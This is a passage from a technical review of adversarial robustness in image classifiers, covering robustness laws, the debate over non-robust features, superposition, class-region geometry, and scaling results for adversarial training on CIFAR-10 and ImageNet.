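Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, put a number on the size required. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the most that a model's output can change per unit of change in its input. Fitting $n$ data points takes roughly $n$ parameters. Fitting them smoothly takes about $nd$, because a model with $p$ parameters that fits noisy labels more closely than the noise allows must have

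$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \;\gtrsim\; \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

apart from logarithmic factors and terms for the noise level. The proof starts from a single smooth function with Lipschitz constant $L$. In many dimensions its output is nearly the same for almost all inputs (this is the "isoperimetry" assumption), so the chance that it matches $n$ noisy labels is only about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters of reasonable size can express roughly $e^p$ noticeably different functions. For one of them to fit, $p$ has to be at least about $nd/L^2$.

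Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with results from Mądry and colleagues' MNIST networks, but called the comparison "highly speculative". With 60,000 digits and an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law requires $10^6$ to $10^7$ parameters. In the experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at $2 \times 10^5$ parameters and reached 95% at $3 \times 10^6$. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimated that $10^{10}$ to $10^{11}$ parameters would be needed, about a hundred times as many as the robust networks of the time had.

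The ImageNet figure depends almost entirely on the effective dimension, which they took to be a couple of orders of magnitude below the number of colour values. They also cite a published estimate of about 40, which would require only $6 \times 10^8$ parameters for 14 million images, a size that robust networks had already reached. The law gives the minimum size needed to fit the training data smoothly. A network above that size can still do badly on new pictures, and the law may not apply to one that stops training before it fits the noise.

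*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) loosened the law, finding that a number of parameters proportional to $n$ may be enough for a smooth fit on other kinds of data. It also found that a very large dataset can make a smooth fit harder, since noisy points with different labels crowd together. This doesn't contradict Schmidt and colleagues, who wanted correct answers on new inputs, not a fit to every noisy label. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), other researchers have since extended such laws from squared error to the losses common in classification.

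Experiments suggest that size helps. Bubeck and Sellke cite several studies in which larger networks were much more robust, and size improved robustness more than it usually improves clean accuracy. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) reports that more complex models better withstood four gradient-based attacks, but not an attack that uses only the model's output scores. The benefit of complexity may depend on the kind of attack, though misleading gradients could also explain the difference.

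### Existing is not the same as being found

A proof that a robust classifier exists does not show how to find it. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes a failure of adversarial training on synthetic data, where some features separate the classes by a simple pattern of bands and others by a more complex one. When the allowed perturbations were small, adversarially trained networks were robust but used only the simple features. With larger perturbations, a perfectly robust classifier had to combine both kinds of feature, but adversarial training produced classifiers with 50% clean and robust accuracy, the same as guessing.

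Computation can also be an obstacle. Nakkiran cites work by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues on a task where a modest number of examples contains enough information to learn a robust classifier, but no efficient algorithm can learn one if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. Such tasks are artificial, but they show that sufficient data, a large enough network and an efficient training method are separate requirements, all necessary. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) argues that the difficulty in practice is learning robust classifiers that generalize.

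### Data with few underlying dimensions

Photographs may have structure that makes the problem easier. Although a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, Javanmard and Mehrabi (2022), in *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, cite an estimate that the dataset varies in only about 35 independent ways. They modelled such data as $x = \varphi(Wz)$, where $z$ holds $k$ hidden quantities, the matrix $W$ spreads them over $d$ pixel values, and φ adjusts each value separately. For an attacker with budget ε in the $\ell_p$ norm, the most accurate classifier also becomes as robust as possible when

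$$\frac{\varepsilon\, d^{\,1/2 - 1/p}}{\sigma_{\min}(W)} \to 0$$

The denominator is the smallest factor by which $W$ stretches any hidden direction. In their example it equals $\sqrt{d/k}$, or about 9 with the CIFAR-10 figures. An attacker with a fixed $\ell_2$ budget then has little influence on the hidden quantities, and less as the number of pixels grows. The more common rule caps the change to each colour value. In that case $p$ is infinite, $d$ cancels, and the condition becomes $\varepsilon\sqrt{k} \to 0$, so extra pixels no longer help.

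The theorem applies only to the most accurate classifier. A classifier that uses a single pixel stays vulnerable no matter how many pixels there are. However, Javanmard and Mehrabi proved that, for a linear φ, adversarial training of a linear classifier finds a robust solution without using any knowledge of the hidden structure.

They tested the idea on artificial 0s and 6s from a statistical model fitted to MNIST. The most accurate classifier for that model misclassified an image after an $\ell_2$ change of 22.6 when the model had one hidden dimension, 11 when it had ten, and 7 when it had a hundred. The trend is in the predicted direction, but it comes from one image per setting. They also computed the attacks on a separate neural network, so a direct attack on the classifier might have needed much smaller changes.

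Morris and colleagues, whose 2026 theorem limits how far robust training moves the decision boundary, describe their result as the counterpart of Nakkiran's because it allows classifiers of any complexity. Their finite-data version requires at least about $\varepsilon^{-1.5d}$ examples, where $d is the input dimension. With ε at 0.031, that is around $10^{79}$ images even if the dimension is 35 instead of 3,072. The constant in their bound also grows with the dimension. The finite-data theorem assumes that both classes can occur at every point of the input space, whereas Yang and colleagues assume that the classes never meet. The result is good evidence about what unlimited data would permit under smooth conditions, but almost no evidence about what is possible with 50,000 photographs.

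### What better training has gained

Ordinary remedies reduce some of the overfitting. Yang and colleagues added dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, to TRADES with β = 6. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from 48.6% to 52.3% and clean accuracy from 84.5% to 84.7%. With plain adversarial training, dropout raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points but slightly lowered robust accuracy. Each result comes from a single run tested against a ten-step attack, so small differences mean little.

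Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, studied which training images cause the lost accuracy. They singled out images that the network classifies correctly but that an attacker can flip with less than a tenth of the usual perturbation budget. Weakening the training attack on these borderline images hardly changed the network's robustness and, when suitably chosen, improved its clean accuracy. Weakening it on the other images seriously harmed robustness. Full-strength attacks on the borderline images therefore seem to reduce accuracy with almost no gain in robustness.

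Wang and colleagues use a smaller, fixed perturbation for those images. They also train the network so that its prediction for a blend of two attacked versions of a picture matches the blend of its predictions for the unattacked versions. The goal is to make the network's internal values change gradually with the input, as long as the final label stays the same. Wang and colleagues attribute the tradeoff to a mismatch between the two, but the experiment with borderline images doesn't show that this explanation is better than others.

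The gains over standard adversarial training are small. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the method raised an 18-layer network's clean accuracy from 82.92% to 83.69% and its robust accuracy, measured with AutoAttack, from 46.74% to 47.94%. For a wide network, clean accuracy rose from 87.49% to 87.54% and robust accuracy from 50.96% to 51.76%. A second variant raised the wide network's robust accuracy by another 0.34 points, to 52.10%, but lowered its clean accuracy to 82.80%.

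*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* adjusts only about 5% of a pretrained network's parameters, in the hope that the rest will preserve its clean accuracy. On one of the three main architectures tested, this gave better robust accuracy than adjusting all the parameters. The paper still describes the tradeoff as "persistent".

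## Whether the predictive patterns belong to the data or to the network

A network trained on perturbed, relabelled pictures can classify real photographs, so the perturbations must contain information about real photographs. But another network computed them, so they may contain either faint patterns that any learner would find in photographs of cats or traces of that network's peculiar way of representing cats. If every accurate learner will use the patterns, researchers have to make networks ignore them and accept any resulting loss of accuracy. If the patterns come from the way current networks store information, a different design might avoid the problem with less loss of accuracy.

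The argument started in 2019, when the online journal Distill invited researchers to test and comment on Ilyas and colleagues' paper. Engstrom and colleagues published six comments with the original researchers' replies, and three of the comments concern the relabelled pictures.

### Learning from a network's mistakes

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are unperturbed. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, which gave it 63.1% test accuracy, and used its predictions to relabel all 50,000 training images. He then discarded every image whose new label was correct. A new network trained on the remaining 18,768 mislabelled images classified 49.7% of the test images correctly.

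In his other example, Wallace used a digit-reading network to label pictures of clothes, so a dress might be labelled as an 8. A new network trained only on these labelled pictures then read 91.04% of real handwritten digits correctly. Wallace calls this distillation. Labels from a trained network carry information about that network, and a second network can partly reconstruct it from enough of them. He argues that training on Ilyas and colleagues' relabelled pictures is another case of distillation.

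Engstrom and colleagues replied that their experiments work across architectures, so the new network can't be copying the old one's parameters. It can only copy features, which help it classify real photographs only if they predict the correct labels. Suppose a half-trained network associates green backgrounds with frogs and labels a horse in a field "frog". A network trained on such mistakes will label pictures with green backgrounds "frog" and will often be right.

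The reply is correct about usefulness, but Wallace's network learned to recognize digits from images of dresses, which contain no digits. Experiments with relabelled training sets therefore can't show that a learner starting from ordinary photographs would have to find the same patterns.

The relabelled images may also contain more visible information than intended. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured how much the attack links visible features to the random labels. He took ten features from a linear classifier trained to be robust, each provably resistant to $\ell_2$ changes of up to 0.25. A linear classifier using only these features scored 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set when trained on the randomly relabelled images, and 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, when trained on the fixed-rule images. The 23.5% is a lower bound, since a deep robust network might extract more. Goh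 compares it with 88%, but that is apparently the figure for restricted ImageNet, and the corresponding accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 63.3%. A good part of the random-label result may therefore come from visible features.

### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, looked for perturbations with no useful content. When ordinary PGD pushes a dog picture towards "airplane", it may make the picture slightly bluer, because airplanes usually appear against the sky, and a new network could learn something real from the blue. To prevent this, he trained ten more networks $f_i$ for the same task and changed the attack step to

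$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x_t - \alpha\big(\nabla_x L(f, x_t, y_{\text{targ}}) + \mathbb{E}_i[\nabla_x L(f_i, x_t, y)]\big)\Big)$$

The first gradient pushes the attacked network $f$ towards the wrong class $y_{\text{targ}}$. The second keeps the other ten networks on the correct class $y$, so the attack avoids anything that all the networks recognise. With a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, he found:

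| | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a freshly trained network in the same way | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| After fixed-rule training, new network gives the true class | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| After fixed-rule training, new network gives the next class | 40.4% | 75.9% |

A network trained on Nakkiran's perturbations learned to match the visible content to its shifted labels and almost nothing else. Standard networks therefore have weaknesses that don't correspond to any pattern shared across photographs, and an attacker can find them for nearly every image. Engstrom and colleagues noted that the result fits the original trend between how well perturbations transfer to a network and how much it learns from them.

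The results in the ordinary PGD column complicate the feature account. In Ilyas and colleagues' experiment, which used a small $\ell_2$ budget, the new network's predictions followed the hidden patterns 43.7% of the time and the visible content 16.2% of the time. Here they followed the visible content more often. The network still learned a good deal from the hidden patterns, since 23.7% is well above chance, but how strongly networks rely on them evidently depends on the details of the attack.

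Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile pattern. The images are all white or all black, with a little noise in each pixel, and 10% of them have the wrong label. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. He trained a standard network until it fitted 99.9% of its 10,000 training images, including those with wrong labels. A change of 0.01 then flipped its prediction on almost every test image. The network had still been robust after one pass through the data, so memorising the wrong labels seems to have made it vulnerable.

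His most basic objection is to Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a non-robust feature. Given any robust feature, such as a reliable detector of cat shapes, we can define a second feature that has the same value on every photograph that can occur but the opposite value on slightly altered photographs that never occur naturally. This second feature predicts the label just as well, and a tiny change to the photograph reverses it. By the definition, then, every dataset with a robust feature also has useful non-robust ones, so we can't learn anything about photographs in particular from their existence. The important question is which of these functions a network learns, and that depends on the network and its training as well as on the data.

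### Accidents of a single training run

One way to make progress is to change one ingredient at a time and see whether the patterns survive. The smallest change is to the random numbers that set a network's initial parameters. Crawford and colleagues trained four extra copies of a network, with the same architecture and data but different starting values, and averaged their predictions. For each successful attack on the original network they computed

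$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x_{\text{src}}) \,\|\, \tilde f(x_{\text{adv}})\big)}{\rho}$$

where $\tilde f$ is the averaged prediction, $x_{\text{src}}$ the original image and $x_{\text{adv}}$ the attacked one. $JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and $\rho$ is its typical value for two clean photographs from the two classes involved. A score of 1 means that the copies see as big a difference as between a real dog and a real cat. A score near 0 means that the attack affects only the network it was aimed at, and Crawford and colleagues call such a case an "adversarial bug".

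| Budget | Robust accuracy | Successful attacks scoring below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Most successful attacks on this standard CIFAR-10 network exploit accidents of its training run when the perturbation budget is tiny, but almost none do at the usual budget. The scores form a continuum, so the threshold of 0.10 is a convention. The table also shows only what PGD tends to find. Nakkiran's attack succeeded against its target network 98.6% of the time at 8/255 but barely affected other networks.

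Two further results suggest that bugs and shared patterns are different weaknesses. When Crawford and colleagues randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured the attacked images, ordinary adversarial examples kept their false label 95.1% of the time. Examples made by Nakkiran's method kept it only 3.9% of the time and mostly went back to the correct label. The researchers also trained with sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for parameters whose loss stays low when the parameters change slightly. At 1/255, this cut the share of bugs from 64.3% to 27.8% and raised robust accuracy to 79.1%. But the change needed to disturb the shared patterns stayed at about 3 steps per colour value, compared with 13 for an adversarially trained network.

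The four copies had the same architecture, data and training objective as the original. A high score shows that a pattern isn't specific to one training run, but it doesn't show whether the pattern is a property of the photographs or of all networks built and trained this way.

### Learners with a different goal

Li and colleagues changed the training objective. They followed Ilyas and colleagues' filtering procedure to make two versions of CIFAR-10, one meant to contain only robust features and the other only non-robust features. They trained networks on each version in four ways. One used the labels as usual, and the other three trained the network without labels to match two altered copies of the same picture, fill in hidden patches, or remove added noise. They then trained a linear classifier, with labels, on each network's internal values and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the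 same method reached on the original images.

The lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust features, although the two versions are about equally good for ordinary training with labels. Similarly, attacks that changed an image to raise the loss for one training objective had little effect on the loss for another, even within the same network. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training and not "real" features. They compared non-robust features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark planted in the training images of one class.

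The result does refute the strongest version of the feature account, that any learner would find these patterns. The comparison with a backdoor goes too far, however, because a planted mark doesn't appear in ordinary test photographs and so can't help to classify them. There is also a duller reason for the low ratios. In the non-robust version, the visible part of each picture comes from a random image and has nothing to do with the label. A network that learns to fill in missing patches has every reason to describe that visible part and little reason to record a faint pattern on top of it. This would make the pattern useless to such a network even if it were common in photographs. (Li and colleagues also extracted non-robust features from the networks trained without labels, and those transferred badly too, so labels aren't the only source of such patterns.)

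They also took the weak robustness of networks trained on the robust version as evidence that the data are not the only source of vulnerability. Crawford and colleagues dispute this reasoning. If unrelated bugs had caused the failure, successful attacks on such a network should score low, but at 8/255 only 9.6% scored below 0.10. That fits their view that such a network goes back to using non-robust features. But they partly concede the other side's point, since they also say that a dataset doesn't uniquely determine its features and that the features depend on how a network processes the images.

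### Fragments of visible things

Jacob Springer, Melanie Mitchell and Garrett Kenyon proposed in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that many fragile features respond to small parts of visible things, such as noses or whiskers. If so, filtered pictures would still contain fragile features. The alternative is that fragile features respond to quirks of the dataset unrelated to those parts.

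To test this, they trained classifiers on relabelled pictures, where only fragile features should help, and tested them on images filtered through a robust network, where only robust features should help. If the two kinds of feature had nothing in common, the classifiers would do no better than chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. Classifiers trained with random labels scored 21% to 23%. Those trained with a fixed rule, which controls for the leakage that Goh measured, scored only slightly above chance, at 11% to 14%, but on a nine-class version of ImageNet they scored 22% to 24%, about twice chance. The fixed-rule scores probably understate the overlap, because the rule teaches a classifier to give visible shapes the wrong label.

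Springer and colleagues also asked which features different networks have in common. A standard network scored 58.3% on images filtered through another standard network, but 79.9% on images filtered through a slightly robust one. They suggest that a photograph of a dog contains many small, fragile features, and that each network learns its own subset of these while all of them learn the larger shape. If so, the fragile features are in the data, but the network's design and training determine which ones it relies on and how heavily.

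### More features than dimensions

Gorton and Lewis attribute the fragility to how networks store features. A common assumption in research on the insides of networks is that each feature corresponds to a direction in a hidden layer, and that the layer's activity is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. A layer with $n$ units has room for only $n$ directions at right angles. But most features are absent from most images, so a network can store many more than $n$ if it lets the directions overlap slightly. This is superposition. The overlaps cause interference. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$, feature $j$ appears to have an extra strength of

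$$a_i \langle \vec f_i, \vec f_j \rangle$$

where the brackets measure the overlap between the two directions. On ordinary images only a few features are active and the network can suppress the small errors. An attacker can activate many at once. Suppose the "cat" direction has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 100 other directions (the numbers are invented). Raising each of those features by only 0.1 adds 0.01 a hundred times, or 1 in total, which may be as much as a real cat adds. The arithmetic is the same as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear account, but with hidden features in place of pixels.

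The idea comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which reported that small networks became easier to attack as they packed in more features per dimension, but was tentative about how much this explains in practice. Gorton and Lewis extended those experiments in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025). Their toy networks were trained to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. A network stores more features when they are rarer in the data, so the researchers controlled superposition by varying how rare the features were. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip where the networks stored features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training lowered the number of features per dimension. The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than that number alone would predict, so how the features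 overlap must matter too.

For real networks, the evidence covers only the effect of adversarial training on superposition, not the reverse. Gorton and Lewis compared versions of an 18-layer ImageNet network that had been through adversarial training of different strengths. They couldn't count the features directly, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activity from a few entries in a large dictionary of features. The rebuilding error was smaller in more robust networks. They read this as less superposition and could think of no other explanation, but a robust network's activity may vary in fewer directions, which would make it easier to rebuild regardless of how much its features overlap. They also found that PGD raised the number of active dictionary features in the last stage from about 126 to 351 per image, as expected if the attack works through interference.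 *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) develops a similar account, also with toy models and public datasets.

Interference easily explains why a perturbation looks like noise, since the perturbation activates many unrelated features. It less easily explains how a network can learn from relabelled pictures. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations combine useful features that interfere with one another, but they ran no experiment to test this. For a second network to learn about cats from such a mixture, its own features would presumably have to overlap in a similar way.

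### Classes that fill image space

Salvatore and colleagues set individual features aside and looked at all the images that a network accepts as members of a class. They define a class's "perceptual manifold" as every possible image to which the network gives that class a probability above 90%. To sample it, they start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the probability passes the threshold. They then measure how many dimensions the samples occupy, using the participation ratio:

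$$d_{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Each $\lambda_j$ is the samples' variance along one direction. The ratio is 1 if the samples vary along a single line, and 3,072, the number of pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image, if they vary equally in every direction.

The ratio was about 3,060 for a standard network with 94.78% clean accuracy and about 10 for natural photographs of one class. The summary by Salvatore and colleagues gives a figure of roughly 20 for natural images, but this comes from a different measure, based on distances between neighboring samples. That measure gives at least 500 for the network. By either measure, the network classifies as cats a vast range of images that look like noise to people. The same holds for CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. The set of images that it matched to a string of gibberish had about as many dimensions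 as the set for "a photo of a bedroom".

If a class occupies nearly all directions, every image should lie close to some member of it. In a simplified model where the class is an ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions inside a space of $D$, a random point's average squared distance from it includes a term

$$\frac{D-d}{6}$$

for the directions that the ellipsoid doesn't extend in. With $D = 3{,}072$, this is about 510 when $d$ is 10, and only 2 when $d$ is 3,060.

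Salvatore and colleagues tested the idea on 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness. In the more robust networks, classes had fewer dimensions and lay farther from random starting points. The most robust network still had a participation ratio of about 250, which is 25 times that of photographs. In one network with 71.07% robust accuracy, the classes with the fewest dimensions (deer, dog and horse, at 80 to 140) yielded samples that people could recognise.

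This is a correlation. The study did not vary the dimension of a class to test the effect on robustness, and adversarial training could easily cause both lower dimension and greater robustness. The sampling method also builds in some of the correlation. If a tiny change to random noise is enough for a network to classify it as a cat, the samples remain almost random noise, which varies in every direction. A high participation ratio then partly measures how close the class lies to the starting points. One network had 43.21% robust accuracy even though its classes had between 1,397 and 3,016 dimensions, so a good deal of robustness is possible without class dimensions close to those of humans.

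Salvatore and colleagues argue that their results count against non-robust features as the sole cause, because robust networks shrink the whole set of images they assign to a class instead of ignoring particular patterns. But the feature account can also explain this shrinking. Once a faint pattern is no longer enough for a network to classify an image as "horse", noise with that pattern added drops out of the class, and most of the remaining images have visible horse-like structure.

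### What would separate the accounts

Most of these findings are compatible. Photographs can contain faint fragments that predict the label, networks trained with labels can tend to rely on the same ones, and each network can also have bugs of its own. Large class regions are a geometric description of the result and could follow from any of these causes. Researchers still disagree about how much of the fragility would disappear if networks stored features without interference.

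In toy examples, either cause alone is enough to make a model fragile. In Tsipras and colleagues' dataset, a linear classifier with no hidden layer is fragile because the data contain weak features that predict the label. Gorton and Lewis's toy networks have no labels to predict, but crowding features together in superposition makes them fragile too. How much each cause contributes in a real network is unknown, and Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they can't measure this without a way to control superposition directly.

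With such control, the decisive experiment would be to train networks on the same photographs, to the same clean accuracy and without adversarial training, while varying only the overlap between features. If superposition is the main cause of fragility, robust accuracy should rise steeply as the overlap falls. If the main cause is the photographs, the networks should stay fragile, and new networks trained on their perturbations, relabelled by the fixed rule, should still learn to recognise real images. Class dimension needs a similar test, with training that directly penalises the size of the class regions. If the regions shrink and robust accuracy stays near zero, their size is only a symptom of fragility.

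## Whether the accuracy cost shrinks with data and computing power

Researchers can measure how much clean accuracy robust networks lose without agreeing on the cause. If robustness and accuracy inherently conflict on photographs, robust networks should keep trailing standard ones in clean accuracy, however many images and however much computing power go into training. If the gap comes from too few images or too small a network, it should close. On CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, the setting with the longest record of results, most of the gap has closed, though robust accuracy is still far from 100%.

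### The record since 2018

The table shows the most robust CIFAR-10 network of each year. The figures up to 2024 are from RobustBench, which has no newer models. The 2025 network comes from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* by Wu, Song and colleagues.

| Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Main ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% | Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training |
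| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% | Extra unlabelled photographs |
| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% | Extra photographs, much larger network |
| 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% | The same, with better data augmentation |
| 2022 | 91.58% | 65.79% | Redesigned network (no new record) |
| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% | 50 million synthetic images |
| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 300 million synthetic images, larger network |
| 2025 | 95.76% | 74.97% | Synthetic images, vision transformer, longer training |

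Every new robustness record also had higher clean accuracy than the one before. Between 2018 and 2025, robust accuracy rose by 31 points and clean accuracy by 8.6. From these rows alone, one would conclude that the two rise together.

The rows differ in several ways, but the model list that Croce and colleagues maintain includes some closer comparisons. In 2020 one team trained the same large network with and without extra photographs, and the extra data raised clean accuracy from 85.29% to 91.10% and robust accuracy from 57.14% to 65.87%. A smaller network trained with extra photographs reached 89.48% and 62.76%, so size also helped, but less than data did.

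Synthetic images were at first a poor substitute for real photographs. In 2021, a large network trained with a million of them reached 88.54% clean accuracy, against 92.23% for the same network trained with extra photographs. By 2023, 50 million images from a better generator raised that architecture to 93.25% clean and 70.69% robust accuracy. The leaderboard doesn't count such images as extra data, because the generators learn from CIFAR-10's own training set. The gain therefore suggests that the original 50,000 photographs contain a lot of information that adversarial training fails to extract when it uses them directly.

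Wu and colleagues varied the ratio of synthetic to real images in the training data. Their network was a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and learns how the patches relate to one another. Trained on only the real photographs, it had 77.16% clean accuracy and 56.85% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. With nine synthetic images for every real one, and the same amount of training, it reached 94.40% and 73.77%. Transformers need a lot of data, so a wide ResNet would probably have gained less. Still, the synthetic images raised both accuracies by about 17 points, so robustness did not cause most of the first network's shortfall in clean accuracy.

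### Scores above the record

Two other methods have reported higher robust accuracy than any in the table. *MeanSparse* (2024) starts from an adversarially trained network and suppresses small variations in its internal values. Its version of the 2024 record network first scored 75.28%, but the corrected score is 73.10%, lower than the original network's 73.71%. Its version of the 2023 record network was reported to improve robust accuracy from 71.07% to 72.08%, but the score is now 68.94%. On CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of tiny pictures in 100 classes, RobustBench lists 42.25% for MeanSparse and 42.66% for the original network. The method seems to have weakened the standard attacks without making the networks more robust.

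Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, replaced the last layer of existing robust networks. An ordinary last layer multiplies the network's internal values by a set of weights for each class. Wang's layer measures how far those values lie from a typical point for each class, and computes these points partly from the other images in the same batch. On the 2024 record network, Wang's layer raised robust accuracy from 74.1% to 76.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 93.7% to 91.9%.

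The 76.4% is the highest figure, but there are reasons to leave it out of the table. Wang used his own attack protocol, so the number isn't comparable with the leaderboard's. He acknowledges that the design obfuscates gradients, and he built the protocol to get around that. Scores have tended to fall later for defences like this one, which need little computing power to add to a finished network and are tested by their own developers. Even if the 76.4% is right, the method would have traded clean accuracy for robust accuracy, since clean accuracy dropped by 1.8 points.

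Wu and colleagues' result deserves more confidence because they used TRADES on a standard architecture, and AutoAttack scores have usually proved accurate for ordinary adversarially trained networks.

### Robust compared with what?

A clean accuracy of 95.76% is higher than the 94.78% of the standard network on RobustBench, but that network is old, and much better standard networks exist. Bunzel built VanillaBench to compare robust and standard networks systematically, with 186 robust models in four settings. The gaps below are averages, in percentage points of clean accuracy.

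| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Gap to best standard model | Gap to matched architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 |

Comparing robust and standard models with the same architecture reduces the apparent accuracy gap by between 37% and 55%. This matched gap better measures the effect of the training method, but someone deciding whether to deploy a robust model may care more about the gap to the best standard model, because that is their real alternative.

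Both baselines have faults. CoCa, the best standard ImageNet model at 91.0%, learned from billions of web images before its developers tuned it on ImageNet. Bunzel also reports a comparison intended to exclude models with extra data, but its best figure is still 91.0%, so the filter evidently did not remove CoCa. He warns that the underlying flag is imperfect. Part of the 17.9 points therefore reflects CoCa's data, not attacks.

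The matched baselines probably err in the other direction. For CIFAR-10, some come from the papers that introduced each architecture, which used the training methods of the time. Bunzel found no published standard accuracy for WideResNet-70-16, the large network behind several records, so he used a smaller relative with 95.34%. Another smaller relative, WideResNet-28-10, has 96.0%. The large network would presumably do at least as well, which would make its matched gap too small. Many of the robust networks were also trained on millions of synthetic images, unlike their standard counterparts. The fairest baseline would be a standard network with the same architecture, the same synthetic images and an equally long training run.

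The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 average 5.9 points below the best standard model in clean accuracy. The average gap is 12.0 points for the full set of 186, which includes models that are small, trained with fast methods or taken from old papers. On ImageNet, the average clean accuracy of new robust models rose from 62.56% in 2019 to 77.35% in 2024. The best standard accuracy rose less, from 87.54% to 91.0%, so the gap fell from 25 points to under 14.

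The accuracy gap is largest on CIFAR-100, at 21 points even for the ten most robust models. CIFAR-100 has only 600 images per class, a tenth as many as CIFAR-10, so a shortage of data should also hurt most there. Wu and colleagues' transformer reached 82.45% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, 7 points above the leaderboard's first entry, and its robust accuracy was slightly better.

### A scaling law for adversarial training

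Bartoldson and colleagues produced the 2024 record as part of a study of how far such gains can go. They trained wide ResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic images. The images came from generators of varying quality, which they measured by FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images that is zero for a perfect generator. They then fitted a formula for the loss on test images:

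$$L = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{c}}{D^{b}} + E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{e}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows. The third is a floor that better images can lower but a larger network or dataset cannot. With one of the best generators (an FID of 1.76), the floor was 0.56, and for a hypothetical perfect generator it is 0.48. The formula also gave accurate predictions for two generators left out of the fitting.

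Training takes about $7{,}822 \times N \times D$ arithmetic operations, whereas the usual estimate for a language model is $6 \times N \times D$. Adversarial training accounts for a factor of nine in the difference. Most of the rest comes from convolution, which applies each parameter at many positions in the image. According to the formula, the best way to use more computing power is to increase the size of the network and the number of images at about the same rate.

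The formula implied that the previous record network was too large for the amount of computing power used to train it. A network with 79 million parameters then reached 71.59% robust accuracy, while one with 267 million had reached 70.69% with the same amount of computing power. The new record network was then trained on 300 million distinct images, some of them repeated for a total of 500 million, using over $10^{21}$ operations.

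Even with perfect images and unlimited computing power, robust accuracy is forecast to level off near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues put human performance at about the same level, and estimate that a network would need roughly $10^{30}$ operations to reach it, hundreds of millions of times as many as the record run used. That would take 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024 about 3,000 years.

The $10^{30}$ estimate supports the conclusion that scaling alone won't be enough, but little more. By the compute formula above, the largest run used for the fit took about $2.5 \times 10^{20}$ operations, so the estimate extrapolates by a factor of four billion. The predicted curve is also almost flat near the plateau, so a small error in the plateau's height can change the required computing power by orders of magnitude. An alternative formula gave a floor of 0.52 instead of 0.48.

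The scaling law's constants also come from one family of networks. Bartoldson and colleagues called for better architectures and training algorithms, and suggested testing the law on transformers. Wu and colleagues' transformer has since beaten the record network by 1.3 points of robust accuracy and 2.1 points of clean accuracy. A new architecture may therefore shift the curve, though a gain of 1.3 points still leaves robust accuracy well below 90%.

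The law has a more basic limitation as evidence about the accuracy cost. Its loss $L$ is the TRADES loss, which adds a term for unaltered images to a term for attacked ones, and a lower limit on the sum doesn't determine how much of it comes from the first term. The law therefore predicts a limit on robustness, but not whether clean accuracy could eventually match that of a standard network.

### Attacked images that people also get wrong

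A plateau at 90% could be an artefact of the formula, or it could mean that some attacked images no longer match their labels. To check, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images that their record-setting network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three team members labelled the attacked versions and then the originals, and rated their confidence as high or low each time. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked versions.

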